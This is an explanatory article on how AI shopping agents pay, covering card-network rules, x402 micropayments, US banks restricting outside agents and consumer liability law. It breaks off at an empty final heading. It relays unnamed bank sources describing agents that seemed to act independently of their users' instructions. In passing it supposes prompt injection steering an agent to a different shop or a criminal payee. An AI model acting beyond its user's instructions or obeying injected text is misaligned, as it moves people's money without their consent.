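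On the ninth day, while she is at work, the price drops to S$140 a ticket. Two tickets and a S$12 booking fee come to S$292. The agent puts the tickets in the basket, signs the order and submits its token. The network can confirm that this is the agent she named, that the site is the one she approved, that her permission has not expired and that S$292 is within the limit. The issuer checks her credit as usual and approves the payment.

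If the booking fee were S$25, the total would be S$305 and the payment should fail. It should also fail if a prompt injection caused the agent to buy from a different site. This is an advantage over relying on the agent's judgement, because the limit still works when the agent has made a mistake or been manipulated.

The specification allows both price ranges and budgets as spending limits, according to an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body. The difference matters if the confirmation page fails to load and the agent orders again, as may have happened with Muse's hotel booking in Santa Monica. A S$300 budget for the whole task should block a second pair of tickets, while a S$300 limit on each payment would let the agent buy both pairs for S$584.

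Suppose the agent buys two seats on opposite sides of the hall. The customer wanted to sit with her friend but never said so. The price, the shop and the number of tickets are all correct, so the purchase passes every check. The IETF draft also points out that the limits don't tie a purchase to the circumstances at the time. If the organiser postponed the concert on the eighth day, the customer's permission would still be valid on the ninth.

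### McLaughlin's case for control

In an interview published on 12 October, McLaughlin argued that the key is to know which agent is making a purchase, who permitted it and what it may buy. According to Umoh, he also wants to bring people back into the process so that a customer can still refuse a purchase when her agent misbehaves.

His argument is strong when an agent exceeds its permission, because Agent Pay can reject an unknown agent, an unapproved shop or an overspend before any money moves. But his three questions don't cover whether the customer meant the agent to do what it did, which is the last item on Athinathan's list for banks. The agent that bought the separated seats was known, permitted and within its limits. Umoh makes the same point with a non-refundable flight booked on the wrong date.

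Asking the customer to approve the seats would help if she looked at the seating plan. But she was at work, and cheap tickets might sell out before she replied, so the example would lose part of its appeal. Each customer has to choose between speed and a chance to say no, and should probably choose differently for a S$20 cinema ticket and a S$2,000 holiday.

Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, has been less reassuring than McLaughlin. In an interview with Yahoo Finance, he focused on consumer protection problems that the payments industry had not yet solved, according to the Miami Herald.

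### What the record settles in a dispute

If the customer tells her bank that she never let any agent buy tickets, a signed instruction from her phone is strong evidence against her, unless someone else could have used the phone. The record would also show whether the agent had a S$300 limit and which basket it paid for. Without such a record, honest sellers may be unable to prove that the customer authorised the purchase.

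The record mostly helps the ticket site in the case of the separated seats, because it shows that the site sold what the agent ordered and that the agent kept to the customer's limits. It doesn't show why the agent chose those seats or whether it saw a pair together for the same price. That information may exist only in the records of the agent's supplier.

*When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, found that neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guides have a reason code for agent purchases or a field for the customer's instruction. A bank can presumably attach a record of that instruction as a supporting document, but there is no published standard for how much weight to give it.

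### No public Mastercard rule on who pays

Mastercard has published no specific rule on who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, found in May 2026 that Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents. In November, Chargeflow found nothing about disputes on Mastercard's Agent Pay pages. The Verifiable Intent specification expressly excludes dispute resolution. Sataua reports that when Fortune asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard referred to Verifiable Intent and did not name anyone.

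Mastercard promised that agent payments would have the same protections as other card purchases. Those protections help if the tickets never arrive or a thief takes over the account, but they help very little with the separated seats, because ordinary card purchases aren't protected against bad choices either.

The existing rules therefore have to cover a kind of payment they weren't written for. According to FBT Gibbons, they divide payments into those that a cardholder starts while present and those that a seller starts later under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription. The concert customer's payment would fit neither category well if she had let the agent choose the shop, because she was at work when it paid and might never have dealt with that shop before.

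Chargeflow expects who bears the loss to depend on the complaint and on how the agent paid. If the customer alleges fraud, the issuer typically bears the loss when the agent used an authenticated token, and the seller bears it when the agent typed in a card number. If the customer complains about the goods, the seller loses unless it can show that the order matched both its listing and the customer's instruction. No card rule makes the agent's supplier pay. Chargeflow sells services to sellers who worry about such losses, but its reading fits how chargebacks work between banks.

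### Visa and American Express

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025 with Cloudflare, does much the same job as the first part of Agent Pay. The agent signs its requests so that a shop can recognise it, connect it to a known customer and receive payment details. Visa also wanted shops to be able to use the protocol without writing new code.

Visa has gone further than Mastercard in its written rules. It released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Chargeflow reports that the October edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if she had made the payment herself. Another rule requires the agent to buy only within the criteria she set. Read literally, the two rules could leave her responsible for a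 purchase that broke those criteria. Visa has not explained how an issuer should apply them in a dispute, and consumer law or the bank's terms might lead to a different result.

American Express takes almost the opposite approach with Agent Purchase Protection, which covers agents' mistakes. It applies only if the customer approved the agent and the agent sent a signed record of what she wanted to buy. American Express can make this promise more easily because it runs its own closed network, while Visa and Mastercard would need thousands of banks to agree.

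| Network | How it recognises an agent | Published position on an agent's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard | Registration, a token for each agent and signed web requests | No public rule specific to agents |
| Visa | Signed web requests and a token | The cardholder is responsible for a registered provider's actions; no separate dispute procedure |
| American Express | Registration and a signed record of the intended purchase | Covers eligible cardholders; has not said how it treats sellers |

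In the case of the separated concert seats, the customer's chance of getting her money back could depend on her card. With American Express, she might have a claim if the company counts the seating as the agent's error, though it could argue that the agent did everything she asked. Visa's rule would treat the purchase as her own. With Mastercard, she would have to ask her bank whether she has a claim.

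### Live payments in Singapore

Mastercard completed its first live agent payment in Singapore with the banks DBS and UOB in March 2026. An AI agent from the payment company CardInfoLink booked a ride to Changi Airport through hoppa, a transport booking service. Mastercard reports that the payment used a token and a passkey, a digital key that people usually unlock with a fingerprint or face scan.

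The payment shows that Agent Pay can work with Singapore banks, but not how the system would handle thousands of customers or an agent that orders a ride for the wrong day. The customer also confirmed the purchase, so it was closer to ordinary online shopping than to an agent buying concert tickets while its user is at work.

Visa has a wider testing programme in Singapore with 13 banks and financial technology companies, including DBS, OCBC, UOB and Standard Chartered. Its first phase lets them try out agent payments in a controlled environment. A bank's participation therefore doesn't mean its customers can already give any agent a Visa token.

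### Whether Muse uses Agent Pay

Roberts writes that Agent Pay makes it easy for Muse to carry out transactions, which suggests that Muse already uses it. Neither company appears to have confirmed this. None of the three checkout routes that Kaziukėnas found in the app requires Agent Pay. A single-use card from Link might run on Mastercard's network, but that alone would not make it an Agentic Token. Mastercard also has a conversational shopping tool called Shopping Muse, which is unrelated to Meta's agent.

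Amazon's complaint in September is some evidence against the idea. Agent Pay relies on agents that identify themselves to shops, and Amazon said Muse did not. Meta could have changed this since, or Muse might identify itself only at shops that welcome it.

A customer in Singapore who saves a DBS or UOB Mastercard in Muse should therefore not assume that her bank will know an agent made a purchase or have a signed copy of her instructions. She can ask the bank whether it supports Agent Pay for Muse.

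## Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines and payments of a few cents

Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines on 10 June 2026 for the small purchases that AI agents make while working for businesses. An agent may buy a hundred small items during one task, such as a page of market data, a stock photograph or a few seconds of computing time. Each item may cost only a few cents, the seller is often software too, and often nobody approves the individual payments. By contrast, a personal agent that buys a pair of shoes makes one purchase, and its user usually sees the price first.

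The older Agent Pay gives a consumer's agent a token for paying shops. Agent Pay for Machines handles rapid streams of small payments, some for fractions of a cent. Mastercard (2026) gives the example of a logistics agent that reserves a loading bay, buys temperature data for refrigerated cargo and pays warehouse fees as a shipment moves. Christian Rau, a senior vice-president at Mastercard, describes the two kinds of payment as complementary, according to EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

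Buying headphones through Muse doesn't require Agent Pay for Machines, but personal agents may start to face small charges as they browse. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* that Cloudflare has begun testing a service that lets websites charge an agent a small fee each time it uses them. The test is a closed beta for buyers and sellers in the United States. Websites that now block agents could instead charge them a few cents for access.

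### An advertising campaign for $400

In October 2026, Mastercard published a demonstration of the system, *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* Roberts describes the maker of a granola bar who gives her agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign. The money has to cover TikTok or Instagram fees, images, music and a script. He writes that this work once took hours and now takes minutes.

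Mastercard explains the steps with a similar example, a coffee shop that wants to promote itself online. For the granola bar, they would look like this:

1. The agent finds suppliers and gives the owner a plan with an estimated budget.
2. The owner approves the plan, sets a limit of $400 and chooses how to fund it, for example with a card or a stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer tries to keep it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, records her permission.
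3. The agent buys what it needs and pays with electronic vouchers. Sellers can check a voucher at once, without waiting for a blockchain to record each payment.
4. Each seller adds up its vouchers, submits them together and receives the total in the currency it prefers.

The owner makes one decision, in the second step. Suppose the agent then spends $350 on advertisements, $23 on images, music and a script, and $27 on data about which advertisements people are watching, bought in 100 queries at 27 cents each. She would not see any of those purchases before the agent made them.

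The company's own demonstration is good evidence of how it intends the product to work, but not of how often the agent picks a poor photograph. Roberts does not report whether the campaign sold any granola bars.

### How x402 works

According to Roberts, Mastercard built the tool on x402, an open protocol by which a server asks for payment inside an ordinary web request and software pays it. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, introduced x402 in May 2025, though Roberts describes it as part of the internet's original specifications, which Coinbase resurrected "a few years ago". Only the number is that old. It comes from 402 "Payment Required", a status code in the HTTP/1.1 web standard of 1997, like the familiar 404 "Not Found". The standard reserved the code for future use because no payment system of the time could handle such small charges, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI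 Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). A foundation with 40 members, including Visa and Mastercard, has supported x402 since July 2026.

Suppose the granola agent wants one 27-cent answer from a data company and pays with a stablecoin:

1. The agent sends the data company's server a normal web request.
2. The server replies with the code 402, the price, the forms of payment it accepts and the address to pay. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) explains that the reply also includes a nonce, a number meant for one use only.
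3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for 27 cents, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that processes x402 payments for sellers, checks the signature and the amount.
5. The server prepares the answer. The facilitator then records the transfer on the blockchain and pays the network's fee, and the server delivers the data.

The agent needs no account with the data company and no password, so it can buy from a seller that its owner has never heard of. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) describes the server as doing its work after the check but before settlement, so the seller goes unpaid if the transfer then fails. The buyer can also pay for data that never arrives, because x402 does not confirm delivery.

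Lambert told Roberts that x402 is a messaging language that can carry a card payment as easily as a stablecoin. So far, its users have mostly chosen USDC, a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) reports that USDC accounts for 99.6% of the value that the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs found in x402 payments.

### Why a 27-cent card payment loses money

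Small American sellers commonly pay their card processors 2.9% of each online sale plus 30 cents. On a 27-cent sale, the fee is about 31 cents, so the seller would lose nearly 4 cents by accepting the payment. The seller would break even at a price of about 31 cents, and would have to charge more than $14 to get the fee down to 5% of the sale.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that facilitators paid about $355,583 in network fees to settle 136.7 million x402 stablecoin payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. That is roughly a quarter of a cent per payment, regardless of the amount paid.

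| Price | Card fee at 2.9% + 30 cents | Card fee as a share of the price | Base network fee as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 30.1 cents | 603% | 5.2% |
| 27 cents | 30.8 cents | 114% | 1.0% |
| $1.87 | 35.4 cents | 19% | 0.1% |
| $100 | $3.20 | 3.2% | Under 0.01% |

*AI代理耗費五千萬美元加密貨幣 交易責任歸屬難題浮現* (葉, 2026) attributes the problem to card fees of 2% to 4%. But it is the fixed charge that makes small sales impossible, since even a 4% fee on 27 cents is only about one cent.

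Stablecoin payments also have a fixed cost, though a much smaller one. On a payment of a tenth of a cent, the network fee would be more than twice the payment itself. The table also leaves out the cost of converting ordinary money into stablecoins and back. Buyers and sellers hardly notice the network fee now because the facilitator pays it, but facilitators may eventually stop doing so.

Batching can also make cards workable. If the data company charged the granola maker's card separately for each of 100 queries, it would pay $30.78 in fees on $27 of sales. Charging her once for all 100 would reduce the fees to $1.08, or 4% of sales. But until it collects the $27, the company is lending her money, and an agent can run up a large bill quickly.

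Payment companies handle that risk differently. Mastercard guarantees settlement, so a seller can accept vouchers from an agent it doesn't know. In x402's own batching method, the buyer deposits money first and signs a voucher for each request. The Machine Payments Protocol, a rival from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, lets an agent authorise a spending limit at the start of a session and make small payments within it, according to Dune's *Market Data Feeds*.

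### How much agents really buy this way

By September 2026, agents and other software had made over 138 million x402 payments on Base, up from roughly 1,500 by the middle of 2025, and over 87% of them were for less than 10 cents (Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). The count is by Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, and Fortune reported it on 14 October 2026. FintecDaily reports that the biggest category was access to AI models, followed by data and search services.

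Across all blockchains, x402 had carried about 165 million payments worth just over $50 million, an average of about 30 cents each. These totals overstate the actual trade, because making a payment to yourself costs almost nothing and a blockchain doesn't record who owns a wallet.

Ling and colleagues examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 to find out how many went to someone other than the payer. They traced where each wallet's money had come from and checked whether the seller sent it back there. They classed 21% of the payments as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money only circulated within a closed group. Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Another 64% of all payments took place inside groups of linked wallets.

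Some of that 64% may be real business. A company that manages wallets for many customers would fund them all from one account, which looks much the same on a blockchain as one person paying himself. The researchers therefore estimated that genuine trade was between $187,861 and $20.3 million, or 0.4% to 46% of the $44.1 million total. The minimum counts only payments to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue from wallets with no known link to them. The true figure could be well above that, because many real sellers may not be in the catalogue. The maximum includes all payments that the researchers could not prove were fictitious.

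TRM Labs also examined whether AI agents had made the payments, since an ordinary script can use x402 just as well. Hodge started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains and removed about half, including self-payments and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the rest appeared to come from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. He looked for payers who paid varying prices, so his tests would miss an agent that buys the same data every hour at the same price.

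Chainalysis also found that the median new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, expects exponential growth. But quick spending is weak evidence of real demand, because someone generating fake payments would also spend quickly. Ling and colleagues had counted 136.7 million payments on Base by June, only slightly fewer than Chainalysis reported for September. The two counts used different methods, but the small gap is hard to reconcile with steep growth over the summer.

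Some purchases through x402 are real. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine put x402's volume over 30 days at $1.6 million after removing suspicious trades. He bought the data for his article through x402 for 47 cents, and a card payment of that size would have cost the seller 31 cents in fees. Levine invests in cryptocurrency companies, so he has a reason to be hopeful about the technology, but his figure was far below the $24 million that others had reported for the month.

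### Who can reverse the payment

Suppose the granola agent spends $1.87 on a music track that the seller wrongly described as licensed for advertising. If the owner paid by card, she could ask the seller for a refund or ask her bank for a chargeback, because the track did not match its description. The bank might recover the money even if the seller refused.

If she paid with a stablecoin through x402, the payment went to the seller without passing through a bank. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) explain in *Agentic Settlement Protocol* that a basic x402 payment cannot be reversed once it has gone through. A refund is a new payment that the seller must choose to make. If the seller is identified only by a wallet address, she may not know whom to ask. 葉 reports that it is still unsettled who is responsible when an agent makes a bad purchase on a blockchain.

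The basic x402 payment also has no equivalent of the hold that a hotel can place on a guest's card. Mohammadkhani and colleagues propose a similar hold for stablecoins, which would keep the buyer's money in escrow and let her reclaim it if the seller did not deliver by a deadline. An operator would decide when to pay the seller, so the buyer would have to trust the operator not to release the money too early. The three work for XDC AI, which would run the first version, and they had not yet measured its performance in use. Their design makes sense for a flight or a hotel room, but it would be excessive for a 27-cent payment.

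With Agent Pay for Machines, the owner's position probably depends on how she funded the budget. Mastercard's settlement guarantee covers payment to sellers, not refunds to buyers. 葉 reports that Sapan Mandloi, an executive vice-president at Mastercard, considers cards better for larger purchases that may need credit or a dispute process, and stablecoins better for tiny ones.

That division is reasonable because few people would spend ten minutes disputing a 27-cent payment, and the bank would spend more than 27 cents handling the claim. The lack of a refund matters much more when an agent makes the same mistake a thousand times.

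### A limit on the total

Requiring the owner to approve each item would not prevent this. At 27 cents each, $400 buys 1,481 items. If she spent ten seconds on each one, approving them all would take just over four hours, and she would probably stop reading in the first few minutes.

As with the concert tickets, a limit on each payment is not enough. Suppose the granola agent fails to recognise that its data has arrived and keeps buying it, five times a second. A $1 limit on each payment would never stop it, so it would spend $400 in about five minutes and then carry on. A $400 limit on the whole job would stop it there.

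The spending limit has to be somewhere the agent can't change it, and x402 does not provide one. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers a payment service that checks each payment against a budget before signing it, and developers can also set a time when the permission expires (EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026)). Cloudflare lets businesses give an agent its own wallet with a spending limit and a list of approved sellers. The simplest method is to put only $400 in a separate wallet, but this fails if the owner refills it automatically. Chainalysis found that about 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days, so for many agents the amount in the wallet may not be the real limit.

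The agent hands Mastercard's vouchers to several sellers before anyone settles them, so something has to keep a running total or the vouchers could add up to more than $400. Mastercard says its software enforces the spending limit, but its description does not explain how the software keeps that total.

An agent could still spend the full $400 on advertisements that nobody watches. In this campaign, $350 of the budget goes to one or two advertising platforms, so asking her to confirm those orders would take less than a minute and cover most of the spending. The agent could then spend the remaining $50 without asking.

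## US banks' concerns in October 2026 and the law behind them

Amazon blocked Muse from its shop in September 2026, and in October the largest American banks said they were keeping outside agents from moving customers' money. An agent that logs in to a bank account may be able to transfer all the customer's money, so a mistake there can cost far more than a mistaken purchase. On 22 October, six days before Muse's Singapore launch, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that major US banks were detecting unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts. Mills named only American banks and did not identify the agents.

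In most of these cases the customer had given the agent her username and password. The agent was unauthorised because the bank had not agreed to its use, and most banks require customers to log in themselves. Mills told a television interviewer that in many cases customers had given a login to an agent the bank had not vetted, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). A dispute over lost money depends on the customer's permission, so an agent can break the bank's rules while making payments that the law treats as the customer's own.

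### What Axios' sources described

Most of Mills's report relies on unnamed sources. They described agents that contacted banks' call centres, and others that appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Bank executives called the situation horrifying. One official expressed grave concern about agents taking steps that could affect customers' finances.

The claim that agents acted on their own is the most alarming one and the hardest to check. A bank can see what happens in an account but not the conversation in which the customer instructed the agent. An agent that phones the call centre may be acting on its own, or its user may have asked it to get a late fee refunded. Mills' sources also admitted that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. Those banks can't be sure that an agent ignored its instructions. One executive had trouble distinguishing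 an agent that a customer had let in from one that had broken in.

A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, advised customers not to give their usernames and passwords to anyone. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

Anonymous sources told Mills that Morgan Stanley had nevertheless begun blocking outside agents. The denial and this account can both be true, since a bank can act before it has a problem. But the denial is only as reliable as Morgan Stanley's ability to recognise an agent, and it may not cover agents that customers chose to use, since nobody would call those rogue.

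Mills said JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting agents too. Banks were also preparing "day after" plans to secure accounts quickly, or restore customers' access, if something went badly wrong.

### What bank executives said openly

The chief executives had spoken the week before. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported on 19 October that, within a week, the big banks had all taken the position that outside agents could see customers' accounts but not move money on their own. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, included Citi's statement that it did not let third-party agents log in to accounts or carry out transactions directly on its digital platforms.

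Bank of America raised the question of losses most directly. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that a person should approve money before it leaves an account. According to 凤凰网's *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), he did not want customers coming back to the bank because an agent had moved their money and they did not know why or where. Albu reports that the bank is limiting agents' access while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises.

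JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned on the bank's results call about rogue agents that could number in the thousands. He said he would keep outside agents out until JPMorgan had built its own tools for dealing with them, citing the risk to clients and the bank. He did not say who should pay when an agent makes a mistake.

The plainest statement about who pays came from an unidentified person in the banking industry, who said that when customers share their login with an agent, its transactions "cannot be deemed unauthorized". *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026) includes the remark in a text that seems to come from Reuters. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) credits some of the same quotations to Reuters.

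The best evidence of how common the problem was comes from Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, in the same story. He receives a daily report on how many times Schwab has had to block an agent, and "it's not many". He thought people weren't yet using agents that way in their financial lives. He sounded much less worried than Axios' anonymous executives, though Schwab can count only the agents it recognises.

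At a banking conference in June, Chris Ward of Truist predicted that new regulation would come through "a new set of accidents", American Banker reported. Meena Athinathan of Cognizant said regulators had not yet agreed on who is responsible when an agent enables fraud or fails. Until they set rules, she wanted banks to route agents through a single controlled "choke point".

### The deposits that banks could lose

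Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. American checking accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, while an agent could move idle cash to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. Most people never move the money themselves, but an agent could do it every week. A household with $20,000 in a checking account earns $20 a year at the average rate and would earn $800 at 4%.

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. Albu takes these figures from a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. He warned that if every household used an agent in this way, banks could lose much of the cheap money they lend out, which would affect the whole financial system.

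An agent that moved savings in this way would be working as intended, so this concern is separate from mistakes and hackers. Bank executives themselves have raised it with regulators. The security argument could still be right, but banks would have reason to restrict agents even if agents never made an error.

Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu. Officials also think the law may need to be clearer on how a customer authorises software to transact for her and on who is liable when a transaction goes wrong.

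### When American law protects the customer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. Regulation E is the federal rule that implements the Act. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it "without actual authority" and the customer receives no benefit from it, according to the definition quoted in McKenzie's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*.

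The customer's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly she reports it. If a thief takes her card or password and she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer and the thief keeps withdrawing money, she can lose up to $500. She also has 60 days to report an unauthorised transfer after the bank sends the first statement showing one. If she misses that deadline, she can lose everything the thief takes between then and her report, provided the bank can show that reporting on time would have prevented it.

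The bank has to investigate her complaint and, if this takes too long, lend her the disputed money in the meantime. It also has the burden of proof. McKenzie compares this to a court where the bank is prosecutor, defendant and judge, and the default verdict is guilty.

If a customer gives somebody her card or password, the transfers that person makes don't count as unauthorised, even when they go beyond what she wanted, so these protections don't cover them. This exception ends when she tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to make transfers. *AI in banking*, from Backbase, a company that sells software to banks, gives the example of a man who lends a friend his payment cards to buy a sandwich. The friend buys a Tesla instead, and the bank does not have to reimburse the man.

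Regulation E also lists an "incorrect" transfer to or from a customer's account as a separate type of error, which the bank must investigate and correct. The regulation does not define "incorrect".

### An agent that pays the wrong person

Suppose an American customer gives an agent her online banking password and asks it to pay her plumber $600. The agent sends the money to another of her contacts with the plumber's name, and he doesn't answer her messages.

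She loses at most $50 if the transfer counts as unauthorised and she reports it promptly, but $600 if it does not count as unauthorised. The definition of an unauthorised transfer requires a person other than the customer to have started it, and software is not a person. This leaves two readings, and she bears the loss under both. The agent may be her tool, like a banking app, so she started the transfer herself. Or the company behind the agent may have started it, but she gave that company her password, so the exception applies.

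The official commentary on Regulation E also makes a customer fully liable if she gives a family member or co-worker access to her account and that person exceeds the authority given, unless she has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The commentary was not written with software in mind, but it is hard to see why a customer should have more protection from an AI agent than from a family member.

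She can limit further losses by telling the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers. Legally, the bank should then bear most of the loss from any later transfer, even though it may be unable to tell the agent from her. She should also change the password, which stops the agent even if the bank doesn't act on her message.

Her position is much better if a thief steals the password from the agent's supplier and sends $600 to himself. She gave the password to the agent, not to the thief, so the transfer should count as unauthorised and the $50 limit should apply. The anonymous industry source's remark is too broad, because sharing a password with one party doesn't authorise everyone who later obtains it.

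Prompt injection falls between these cases. If a web page tricks the agent into paying a criminal, the criminal never had the customer's password, and the agent had her permission to use the account. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if somebody obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery. The customer could argue that the criminal obtained the use of her account by fraud, and the bank could answer that he deceived the software, not her. *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Faulkner, 2026) describes a similar hijacking and concludes that no established framework divides such a loss between the customer, the bank and the agent's supplier.

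### Where American lawyers disagree

The Consumer Bankers Association warns in a white paper that customers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make" because the limits on their losses may not apply once they have handed over a card or password. The association represents banks, and this view would cost them least, but it also follows from the wording of the exception.

John Lande, a lawyer at Dickinson Bradshaw, thinks banks may end up paying for agents' mistakes without realising they had taken on the risk. In *New Reg E Liability* (2026), he imagines an agent that uses a customer's debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets, a variation on a real mistake by an AI ordering system at McDonald's. He suggests the customer could argue that the purchase was an "incorrect" transfer, or that she handed over her card details because somebody misled her about what the agent would do.

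Neither argument looks strong for an ordinary mistake. In the plumber case, the bank sent $600 to the account it was told to pay. If that payment counts as incorrect, so does every payment a customer regrets, and the exception for people with access would mean very little. "Incorrect" better describes a payment where the bank sends the wrong amount or pays the wrong account. The second argument requires deception, and a product that works badly is not necessarily a fraud. That argument might succeed against a company that promised its agent could never overspend while knowing that it could.

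Lande also sees a difficulty for the customer that is greater with purchases than with transfers. To count as an unauthorised transfer, a payment must bring her no benefit. Somebody who receives 260 nuggets, or headphones that don't fit her phone, has still received something. The customer whose $600 went to a stranger at least meets that condition.

### Why the banks worry anyway

Even if the law puts most of these losses on customers, banks have difficulty proving that a particular customer is liable. A customer who reports that she never sent the $600 may have forgotten that she gave an agent her password, or may choose not to disclose it. The bank's records show her usual login and perhaps her usual device. To rely on the exception, the bank has to prove that an agent made the transfer and that she gave it access, but the agent's supplier holds the best evidence of both.

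Banks also find it harder to pass on losses from transfers than from card payments, which they can often recover through a chargeback. McKenzie explains that Zelle, a service for instant transfers between American bank accounts, has no equivalent, so the bank must pay for any refund itself. He argues that this is why banks look so hard for reasons to refuse Zelle claims. It would also explain why they are willing to test agents that pay with card tokens but shut out agents that log in.

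The Consumer Bankers Association also expects customers to turn to their banks for help when a purchase goes wrong, whoever is legally responsible, and expects enquiries to multiply as agents make more payments. A bank has to pay someone to investigate a $600 claim even if it owes the customer nothing.

### The rules for credit cards

Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, and its Regulation Z, which limits the customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50, however late she reports it. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person who paid had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority is authority that somebody seems to have because of what the customer did, such as handing over her card. An agent that buys the wrong thing with a card she gave it would normally have at least apparent authority, so the $50 limit would not normally apply.

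The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the card networks have voluntarily gone further than the law by reducing cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments to zero and giving them extra chargeback rights. The extra rights also cover debit cards, but not transfers that an agent makes from inside a bank account.

| | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rule | Regulation E | Regulation Z |
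| Most the customer can lose to a thief | $50 or $500, and more if she ignores her statements | $50 |
| An agent with her permission makes a mistake | Probably her loss | Probably her loss |
| A shop takes payment and sends nothing | Regulation E does not help; chargeback rights cover debit cards | She can dispute the charge by law and through a chargeback |

A credit card is therefore the safest of these for an agent to use, though the third row is the same for both. The customer also doesn't have to pay a disputed credit card charge while the dispute is open, whereas with a transfer, money she may need for rent has already left her account.

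### Read-only access and Muse's link to bank data

Most banks allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. Banks already give budgeting programs such as Quicken the same kind of access. Citi's ban has an exception for read-only access through certain open banking providers, companies that pass on account data with the customer's consent.

Muse gets its bank data through Plaid, one of the best known of these companies, and the connection has been available since the American launch. McGuirk (2026) reports in *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* that users can share their balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information with Muse. Plaid connects to more than 12,000 financial institutions and apps in the United States, and users can manage their connections on a Plaid website.

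At many large banks, the customer makes such a connection by logging in on the bank's own page and choosing which accounts to share. The bank then gives Plaid a token for those accounts. Muse never receives the password, and the customer can cancel the token without changing her login.

Plaid promises in its announcement that people can "take action" through conversations with Muse, but the four Plaid products it lists as the basis for such a service (Transactions, Investments, Liabilities and Balance) all supply information. The connection therefore appears to be read-only in practice, although the announcement doesn't use that term. An agent with only this connection could have told the customer that the bill was due and left her to pay it, but it could not have sent $600 to the wrong plumber.

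However, limiting an agent to read-only access does little to protect banks' deposits. Muse could still show a customer that the $20,000 in her checking account would earn $800 elsewhere. She would have to move the money herself, but that takes only a few minutes, and some customers would do it. Banks permit read-only access anyway, which suggests that deposits are not their only concern.

The data is sensitive even when nobody can use it to move money. A criminal who knew a customer's balances and recent payments could pose convincingly as her bank. Meta's employees had also complained about Muse revealing private information.

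### Whom fraud managers blame

Darwinium, a company that sells fraud detection, asked 500 fraud, risk and security leaders who should be responsible when a transaction by an agent goes wrong. Of these, 39% named the AI provider, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank. Faulkner, Darwinium's chief executive, published the results before Muse launched and does not explain the remaining 16%.

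The most popular answer, that the company supplying the agent is liable, has the least support in existing rules. Like the chargeback rules, Regulation E and Regulation Z give the customer no claim against that company, and Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does. The customer would have to sue under ordinary contract or consumer law, which few people would do for $600.

The survey measures opinions about who ought to pay, and bank fraud managers have an obvious reason to prefer that an AI company pays. Still, only a fifth of respondents chose the customer, who is most likely to bear the loss now. That gap suggests customers may not keep bearing it once more people lose money.

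In the same survey, 55% of respondents reported seeing legitimate activity by agents connected with customers' accounts. This supports the Axios report's more modest claim that customers were already letting agents into their accounts. Faulkner says the banks Darwinium works with can't reliably distinguish a customer from her agent. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since he sells a product meant to do this, but Ward said much the same about his own bank.

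### Does blocking make customers less safe?

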